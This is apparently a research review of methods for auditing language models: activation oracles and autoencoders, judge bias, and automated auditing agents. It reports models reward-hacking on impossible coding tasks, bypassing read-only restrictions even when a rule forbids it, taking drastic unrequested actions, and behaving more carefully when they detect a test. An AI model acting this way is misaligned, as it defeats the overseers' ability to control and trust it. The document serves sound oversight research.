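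Patchscopes had another advantage because it made 32 attempts at each question. If each attempt had a 1% chance of naming the right answer, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28% of cases. Li and colleagues checked this on the shuffled facts by asking a text-only model each question 32 times. It scored 19% on both sports and board games, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes, so most of the apparent success needed no activations. Patchscopes' scores also depended on how the code ran. Its average on the earlier benchmark was 0.38 when the code ran on several GPUs in parallel and 0.49 when it ran in sequence.

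Karvonen and colleagues replied with a better-trained tool. They rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people, using ordinary words for the facts, and applied oracles that had been trained only on the original models. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the broader training made no clear difference there. The prompt contained only a name and the oracles had not been trained on the facts, so accuracy above the guessing rate has to come from the target. An auditor could measure that rate by running the same oracle on the original model, which never learned the facts.

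The swap that Torrielli and colleagues ran with three secret words supports the same conclusion, since one tool gave different answers for three targets given identical text. Verbalizers can therefore report information that only the target has, but they often fail on hard questions. An auditor should not treat a missing or negative answer as evidence that the target lacks the information.

### Identical words in different contexts

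In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks where recovering the nearby text would not help. One task used puzzles in two forms. The complete form might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete form only its floor area. They found 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target wrote while working on both forms, so the phrase alone did not show which form the target had read.

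The oracle gave the same classification for both contexts in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and when nothing was missing, it reported that something was 59% of the time. This suggests it relied on the words themselves. But the target may not have detected the gap either, in which case its activations would contain nothing to report. An auditor can check this by training a simple classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. If the classifier succeeds on new puzzles and the oracle fails, the activations contain information that the oracle missed.

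On another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. Because of the tool prior, it repeatedly answered "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was −8369.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, falling to about 5% after the researchers excluded answers that a language model could give from the preceding text. They then edited the target's earlier reasoning while keeping the probed words the same. In one case, the original reasoning used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the probed words. Across 15 edited examples, every correct change in the explanation repeated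 a keyword from just before the probed words.

The oracle beat text-only baselines in a few settings:

- Given four possible reasons for a change in reasoning, it chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the probed words. That is a difference of about three questions.
- It recovered the preceding tokens with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 45%, compared with 19.5% for the text-only model. This is close to what the oracle had practiced.
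- The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations, weakly enough that the text hardly changed. A language model reading the text noticed nothing, but the oracle detected the change.

The baselines in the first two comparisons were weak because they were given only a few words, while the activations could carry information from all the text before those words. A fair text-only baseline needs the full context. The pirate test is more convincing because the difference was in the activations and barely showed in the text.

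Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (bending answers to suit the user), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the target had been sycophantic. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had also measured the AUC on their sycophancy test and found only 0.60, but they used just 20 prompts. The dispute is unresolved. Even so, an auditor who gets a string of "No" answers should look at the scores behind them.

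The original oracle's explanations also improved when it received more activations. When Bauer and colleagues gave it only the last activation before a change in reasoning, its explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5. With the last 50 activations they averaged 2.10, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's average from the full text.

### True themes with false details

An NLA receives no question, so the auditor cannot suggest an answer to it. It still makes false statements, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied those about the input text, which are the easiest to check. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each claim and judge whether the document supported it.

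Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names, and specific details such as quotations were less reliable still. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA correctly described the subject but falsely listed the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real historical source, as mentioned in the text. Most false claims were related to the passage in this way, so they can look credible to an auditor who knows the topic but does not check the text.

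The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final token had appeared earlier. Repeated claims were more often true, and the team gives them more weight in practice. But the ten activations come from overlapping text and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports.

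The reconstructor may provide another check, because deleting a claim that reflects the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results varied too much between texts to determine whether any single claim was true. A false detail can help reconstruction by pointing to the right topic, which may be why training doesn't remove it.

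For the Claude models, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but work on open models found that explanations got worse. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as an ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was trained. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models. In the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

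Those percentages probably overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about the target. The judge saw only the text before the activation, so it could mark a correct description of what the target predicted would come next as unsupported. But many claims were plainly wrong. For a text that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It showed that the text was about someone's real name but was no help in finding out the name.

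Lek and colleagues measured useful detail separately, using pairs of similar texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge was given only a description and had to identify who lent the book. Early in training, the judge typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the matching description as with the description of the other text. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio was three to eleven, even as false claims increased.

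This explains how an NLA can be useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as evidence. The claims auditors can check are about the input, but auditors usually want to know what the target computed from it. No one has measured an error rate for claims about that computation, and the error rate for claims about the input may not apply to them.

### What newer training recipes improved

Bauer and colleagues rebuilt the oracle's training questions to discourage text inversion. A second language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. They also gave activations from five neighboring layers to the oracle and strengthened the injected signal.

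These and other changes raised the average score on the team's own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for chance. The score for avoiding hallucinations reached 84.6%, up from 68.8% earlier in the sequence of changes. Answers also became more specific, which makes them easier to prove wrong. But the researchers describe the capability gains as marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

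They also tried an unusually demanding text-only baseline, a model trained on the same task as the oracle but given the full text and no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence. The result would not be surprising, because the model was a copy of the target and could compute the same activations by reading the same text. A fine-tuned target is different, since the unmodified copy lacks whatever the fine-tuning added.

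For NLAs, Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero. The reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the description, so training does not reward the true statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy could point up or right, the description "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose right.

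Compared with the standard method, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction. More than half of the claims still lacked support, so individual statements are not safe to quote. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims, with extensions such as using activations from several layers and positions.

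Sampling an existing oracle repeatedly can help an auditor identify its more reliable answers. On a test with secret words, Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten samples and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. Out of 100 cases, an auditor using this rule would get about 18 correct answers, one wrong answer, and no answer for the other 81.

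*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. When the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly worked best. For free-text answers, agreement across 20 samples worked best and needed only five known secret words for tuning. But an oracle that always answers "10" also produces perfect agreement, so agreement means little until the auditor has measured the tool prior.

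### The controls in order

The first three controls require only the tool and the text, so the auditor can use them to rule out many findings before testing a second target.

1. **Fix the question and the scoring.** The answer should not be obvious from the input. The auditor should write several neutral wordings in advance, because small changes matter. When Li and colleagues asked about a passage on a New Zealand coin, "monetary unit" produced "the New Zealand dollar" and "national currency" produced "the fifty-cent coin". A suggestion in the question, such as "I think the answer is...", can also change the reply. For an NLA, which takes no question, the auditor should decide beforehand which statements will count as a hit.

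2. **Remove the target's signal.** The auditor measures the tool prior with a blank activation and with activations from unrelated texts, noting which answers appear as often as before. Jakkli and colleagues recommend this as a standard check.

3. **Run a text-only baseline.** It should receive the full context that the target read, and have the same answer format and number of attempts as the verbalizer. If it does equally well, the finding may still be true of the target, but the activations have added no evidence for it. Censored topics need extra care, because the baseline and the oracle may both know what the target withholds.

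4. **Compare identical words in different contexts.** The auditor finds the same phrase in two transcripts where the target should be in different states, and takes activations from that phrase alone. A simple classifier should first confirm that the activations differ in the relevant way. If the tool's answer changes, the auditor should also check whether it merely repeats a word from just before the phrase.

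5. **Measure the off-target rate.** The auditor applies the same tool to close copies of the target that lack the property, using the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why a hit rate alone is not enough. The tool had to find each target's secret word, and for one base model it mentioned "book" in 40% of the descriptions of targets whose word was something else. Each description counted as a hit if any of four samples contained the word, so a 12% chance per sample would be enough to produce that rate.

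6. **Repeat across samples and positions.** Claims that recur deserve more weight, provided that they did not also recur in the second and fifth controls. The auditor should report how many cases the agreement rule discarded.

7. **Check the claims that can be checked.** The auditor takes a random sample of the tool's statements about the input text and compares them with the text, counting themes, names and quotations separately. If most of the names are wrong, a name that the tool gives for something inside the target needs confirmation from another method before it goes into a report.

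## Choosing between a tool built from the target and an unrelated one

Most verbalizers start as copies of the target, because a copy's activations have the same format as the ones it reads. But a copy also shares the target's training, so it may know the same facts and make the same mistakes. A tool built from another company's model probably makes somewhat different mistakes, but it must learn an unfamiliar format and may learn it badly.

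### How much better a copy reads

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured the advantage. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B, for which a feature dictionary with written descriptions already existed. They trained five language models to produce an entry's description from its direction alone. They then tested each model on 1,550 unseen entries and, without further training, on whole activations from ordinary text. For whole activations, a simulator used the description to predict which tokens would produce similar activations, and the score is the correlation with the real pattern. Both scores below are out of 100:

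| Tool built from | Unseen dictionary entries | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (another company's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model: copy the description of the most similar training entry | 58.5 | 38.9 |

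On whole activations, the Qwen tool and the much larger Llama did worse than copying the nearest known description. An auditor could easily miss this, because a tool that interprets activations poorly still writes fluent descriptions.

The previous version of Llama read the target as well as the target's own copy did. Its activations had an average similarity of 97% to the target's, compared with about 0% for Qwen's. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come from compatible activations, and a close relative can have it too.

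Developers can also make an unrelated tool more compatible. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has longer activations than the target, so the researchers added a layer to convert one format into the other. The tool scored 33.8 on whole activations when they first trained this layer to match the two models' activations, compared with 12.6 when the layer started from random values. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) likewise found that models are generally best at interpreting their own activations, although one shared Qwen decoder still recovered substantial information from Llama and Gemma activations.

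A copy of the target also needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training entries, the Llama tool reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while the Qwen tool reached 46%.

### When a copy predicts without reading

When the tool is a copy of the target, some of its accuracy does not come from reading activations. In a second task, Li, Guo and colleagues replaced part of the target's activations with activations from a different text, and the tool had to predict the target's new output. When the target was Qwen3-8B, a copy of it predicted the output exactly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Llama tool. The researchers then trained another copy without giving it the inserted activation, and it still scored 59.9%. More than half of the copy's ten-point advantage therefore remained without the activation. This split is only approximate, because they did not train the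 Llama tool without activations.

In a third task, the target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B". The tool received only the text and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The Qwen copy was right 83.4% of the time and the Llama tool 58.1%. A copy probably does well here because it would respond to the hint much as the target does.

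A tool built from an earlier version of the target is useful for predicting ordinary behavior, but it can mislead an audit. If a developer fine-tunes a hidden goal into the target, the tool will tend to predict what the target would have done without that goal. The auditor should therefore include a text-only baseline.

### An oracle that stopped reporting the secret

An auditor who suspects a fine-tuned model might train an activation oracle on that model's own activations, expecting it to become a specialist. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each had a secret word: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". The main group learned to give clues without saying the word. The researchers compared three types of oracle, which differed only in the model that supplied their training activations:

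| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The specialist did worst. A second group of targets had learned to refuse requests for the word. These targets were harder for all the oracles to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller, but the specialists still had no reliable advantage.

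The blind spot was mostly limited to each specialist's own word. The researchers also trained a target with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability each oracle gave to each word when the target was giving a clue. The oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" 6% and "moon" 32%. The leaf specialist gave them 1% and 24%, and the moon specialist gave them 7% and 14%.

The specialists still had information about the word. When the target had given a clue, a simple classifier applied to a specialist's activations identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This result alone is not conclusive, because the classifier was trained on examples from every target and may have learned to recognize the individual models.

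The researchers got better evidence by removing the changes that oracle training had made to the specialists, six layers at a time. Without the changes in the middle layers, 18 to 23, all five specialists gave their hidden word 1.5 to 3 times as much probability. Removing the changes in the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, so undoing training did not help in general. The changes in the middle layers had apparently been keeping the word out of the answer.

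The specialist probably learned to ignore the secret because the secret was present throughout its training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question. All the oracles started from the original Qwen3-8B, so the blind spot must have come from the activations. No oracle in the experiment started from the weights of the model with the secret. Such an oracle might also copy that model's habit of hiding the secret.

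The specialists were often confident when they were wrong. On the leaf target's clues, the leaf specialist gave its top answer an average probability of 86% but gave "leaf" only 28%. For the oracle trained on the original model, the figures were 80% and 63%. With the targets that refused, the specialists concentrated their probability on far fewer words than that oracle did. The auditor therefore could not have relied on low confidence to flag the wrong answers, and could have kept them by following the rule of keeping answers that recur across samples.

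The experiment used one base model and five artificial secrets, and nobody yet knows whether the result holds for a real hidden goal or a larger model. Still, an auditor who has the version from before the suspicious fine-tuning can take a precaution with little extra effort, by training the oracle on that version and then applying it to the target. This does not help if the property comes from the original training, because the earlier version then has it too.

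### Censored knowledge in Qwen models

Qwen3 models have learned facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but they often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. Jakkli and colleagues tried to recover these facts with an oracle, using prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang. The oracle always distinguished these prompts from prompts about ordinary topics, but their wording alone was enough to tell them apart.

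The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen3 model, so it had learned the same facts as the target. When its output stated that the target was withholding information about organ harvesting, the researchers could not tell whether this came from the target's activations or from the oracle's own training. An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, the ordinary copy gave more detail about the censored material than the oracle did.

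The oracle sometimes revealed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen when it received no activations. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that oracle training had partly undone the model's censorship. A tool built from the target can therefore either inherit the target's censorship or lose some of it. The test used only three prompts, so it can't show how often either happens.

The answers still provide some evidence. Oracle training probably did not teach the model about Tiananmen, so if the oracle can describe the events without activations, the original Qwen weights probably contain that knowledge. That supports the finding "this model knows about Tiananmen", but the finding "the model was thinking about Tiananmen when it refused" requires a difference between the oracle's answers with and without the target's activations. An unrelated oracle would need the same comparison, because other companies'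 models were also trained on text about Tiananmen.

### Judges that favor themselves and their relatives

The same choice arises with judges. A model that grades its own answers may prefer them because they are better or because they are its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations for 20 models:

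1. Each model answered 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
3. Each model compared its own answer with an equally good one from another model, once in each order. Its choice counted only if it picked its own answer both times.
4. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model consistently picked a designated answer when both came from other models.

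LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Newer models have replaced many of these, so the individual scores matter less than the variation among models.

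Models that were good at judging answers could still be biased for or against their own. Thirteen of the models picked the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points and four disfavored them by more than 8. In four strongly biased models, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when they had to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

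The measure does not fully isolate self-preference. The baseline does not remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, it includes every pair of answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favor itself. The two scoring models also differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which answers counted as equal.

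Choosing a different model as judge removes direct self-preference, but judges also favor models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their answers were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

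Nine judges then marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen had been less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. These are only correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

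Shared errors could produce this bias directly, because a judge tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues add that the judge also penalizes a better model for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

The shared errors described in the first section depend only partly on who made the models. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. On a larger leaderboard of open models, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, regardless of who made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between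 them. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared errors.

### Why agreement between related tools counts for less

When two tools report the same finding, the second adds evidence only to the extent that it would have given a different result if the first had been wrong. Suppose a tool reports a hidden goal in 80% of targets that have one and in 10% of those that don't. A report is eight times as likely if the goal exists. If 10% of the audited targets have such a goal, one report raises the probability that a target has one from 10% to 47%.

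A second tool with the same accuracy and independent errors would multiply the odds by eight again, raising the probability to 88%. Suppose instead that the second tool shares training with the first, and repeats 90% of its correct reports but also 60% of its false ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 57%. If it repeated everything the first tool reported, its agreement would add nothing. The shared training that causes the repeated false reports is the common cause in the first section's diagram.

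Adding more tools does not solve the problem if they share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

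### A rule for choosing the pair

An auditor who can use two tools should read the activations with a model closely related to the target, then choose a second tool that rarely makes the same false reports as the first.

1. **Build the first tool from a relative that lacks the suspected property.** The best choice is usually the version from before the fine-tuning under investigation. The auditor should also take the training activations from that version. If it is unavailable, a sibling with similar activations may do, as Llama-3-8B did for Llama-3.1-8B.

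2. **Require the second tool to read the target at all.** It should come from a different model family, or use a different method, such as a simple classifier on the activations. On facts that the auditor can check, it should beat both a text-only baseline and a lookup of the nearest known description. A tool that fails this test cannot confirm a finding from the activations, and its silence means little.

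3. **Measure how often the two tools are wrong together.** The auditor runs both on targets known to have the property and on close copies known to lack it. Among the first tool's false reports, the auditor counts how many the second repeats, then does the same for the correct reports. Suppose an unrelated tool repeats only 50% of the correct reports but 15% of the false ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 3.3, compared with 1.5 for the relative in the earlier example, even though it misses far more. These rates need a reasonable number of false reports, because two or three can't distinguish 15% from 60%.

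4. **Decide in advance what a disagreement will mean.** If only the related tool reports the finding, the auditor should check whether it gives the same answer without the target's activations. If only the unrelated tool reports it, the related tool may have a blind spot, and an oracle trained on a different relative can test for one. If neither reports it, the auditor can rule the property out only as far as the pair's measured miss rate allows.

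An auditor choosing a judge should exclude the target itself, models from the same company, and any model that supplied training data to the target. The auditor should then check how each remaining judge marks answers from the target whose correctness is already known, since a judge that is fair to one model may still favor another.

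## Checking auditing agents and model judges

Verbalizers and feature dictionaries read what the target has already computed, but an auditing agent takes part in the conversation it reports on. Its messages therefore affect what the target does. A judge then scores the conversation. Both models can influence a finding, even if they come from a different company than the target.

### How an automated audit runs

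Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, shows the usual arrangement. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One audit goes like this:

1. A person writes a *seed instruction* that describes a situation. It may ask for a debugging task with a test that no honest fix can pass, and a user who forbids changes to the tests.
2. The auditing agent builds the situation. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools for the target and sends a first message as the user.
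3. The target replies or calls a tool. The tools are imaginary, so the agent makes up each result before it writes the next message. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. The agent ends the conversation or runs out of turns.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy.

The agent's habits affect the audit at steps 2 to 4. The agent chooses one version of the situation out of many, phrases the requests, and decides how hard to press after a refusal and when to stop. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply, which Anthropic calls prefill. The auditor should make sure the judge doesn't attribute those words to the target. The judge's habits affect the audit at step 5, because a rubric never specifies exactly which cases a word like "deception" covers.

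For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each of two auditing agents ran 181 seeds on each target, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic warns that the averages are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. For example, adding more seeds that invite flattery would probably raise the average sycophancy score without any change in the target.

### How scores shift with the scenario, the agent and the judge

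The choice of scenario can affect an audit's scores more than the choice of target model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether three coding models went beyond what the user had authorized. In one scenario the user only asked questions, in another a colleague's password or token lay in a nearby file, and in a third the model had to edit a file marked read-only. On a scale from 1 to 10, changing the scenario moved a model's average score by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any one scenario. A different model was the most overeager in each scenario, so an auditor who used only one scenario would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

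High rates can also mislead, as in the read-only scenario. The models got around the restriction in 87% to 94% of audits, but they may have taken the error for a broken setting. Lim and Neo repeated the audits with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never got around the restriction, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. The results support a finding of explicit rule-breaking only for Kimi K3.

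The auditing agent can change the result just as much. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution. They varied the agent and gave it either no extra material, a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Each score is the average of about 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10:

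| Target | Auditing agent | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Depending on the setup, an auditor could have reported that Grok 4.5 almost never cheats or that it nearly always does. The transcripts explain little of this difference. Most of the increase remained when the agent received only the abstract of the benchmark paper, probably because the abstract told the agent what kind of cheating to provoke. When the researchers switched to seeds that described reward hacking in different words, the transcripts had no clear effect.

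Comparing two targets under the same agent doesn't always help. In the sycophancy tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok 3.4 when there was no extra material. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. That difference is within the margin of error, so the clear gap between the targets had disappeared.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how much each model contributes to the variation in scores. They ran Norwegian safety scenarios with Qwen models of several sizes in all three roles. For each role they calculated

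partial η² = (variation due to that role) / (variation due to that role + unexplained variation).

The target's share was 0.52, the auditing agent's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. The shares don't have to add up to 1, because each one leaves out the variation due to the other roles. When the researchers added a frontier model as agent and judge, the agent's share rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

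Much of the judge's influence disappears when the auditor compares targets. A strict judge that takes ten points off every score leaves the gap between two targets unchanged. The agent's influence doesn't cancel like this, because changing the agent changes the conversation with each target. Gautam and colleagues found that a weak agent applied too little pressure to reveal problems, while a very strong one lowered even the safe targets' scores so much that the differences between targets vanished. They recommend an agent about as capable as the targets.

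The judge still affects any standalone rate that the auditor reports. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes an audit in which Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took turns writing the scenarios and judging the transcripts. The target was a small Qwen model that the researchers had steered toward encouraging self-harm. The behavior appeared in 99.5% of transcripts with Gemma in both roles and in 89.6% with Sonnet in both. Replacing Gemma with Sonnet as judge lowered the rate by 3.5 points on Gemma's scenarios but by 8.1 points on Sonnet's. An auditor who started with Gemma in both roles and changed only one role at a time would have underestimated the combined effect of changing both.

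The length of the audit also affects its results. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) let the agent take 235 turns instead of 30 and rewind to try new approaches, which typically produced five to nine versions of each conversation. The version with the highest score for concerning behavior scored higher than an ordinary single conversation, partly because it was chosen as the worst of several attempts. Such a result helps show what a target can do, but not how it usually behaves.

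### When the target can tell that it is a test

A target model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than it would with real users. The tools and messages an auditing agent invents often contain signs that the situation is artificial, so an agent that builds unconvincing scenarios can make the target look safer than it is.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one. If audits looked exactly like real use, the rate would be around 50%. For Petri's reward-hacking scenarios it was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The target,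 Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often with these resources as without them.

Some situations look like tests however well the agent builds them. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, borrowed material left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the borrowed material as well raised it to 19.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to label real conversations as tests when they contained harmful requests. A low win rate may therefore reflect an unusual task rather than poor work by the agent.

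Ahlqvist and colleagues improved the agent's messages one at a time. A copy of the target criticized each draft as unrealistic, the agent revised it, and another copy picked the most convincing version. Win rates rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The score for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

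The new audits differed in content as well as realism. In the original ones, GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could not reach anyone responsible. The realistic audits usually provided someone to contact, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with them. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in the original audits but went along with harm introduced gradually during routine work in the realistic ones. The changes in score may therefore be due more to the new situations than to whether the target suspected a test.

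The researchers also found that GPT-5.5's criticism drew the audits away from their assigned subject. They replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, as target, as critic and as the model choosing between drafts. The audits returned to the subject only when Opus was the critic. GPT-5.5 had kept the purpose of the audit in view in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus. The experiment used only ten audits per condition, but auditors who give one model several roles can use the same method to find which role causes a problem.

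Lim and Neo avoided most of the invented material by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had the agent continue it toward the scenario. The win rate was 42% for the continued sessions and 43% for the original ones, compared with 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. These rates aren't comparable with those of Kissane and colleagues, who used different judges and real transcripts from a different set.

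Realism can also hide the behavior under audit. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the opportunities to misbehave came later and in the middle of ordinary material, and some targets missed them. Lim and Neo saw a related problem in several audits, where the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, so it had no chance to misuse them. A judge would correctly score such a transcript as clean, but the transcript doesn't show what the target would have done with the credentials.

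### An investigation that relied on AI readers

Auditors also use agents to read existing transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of this. In July and August 2026, two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check.

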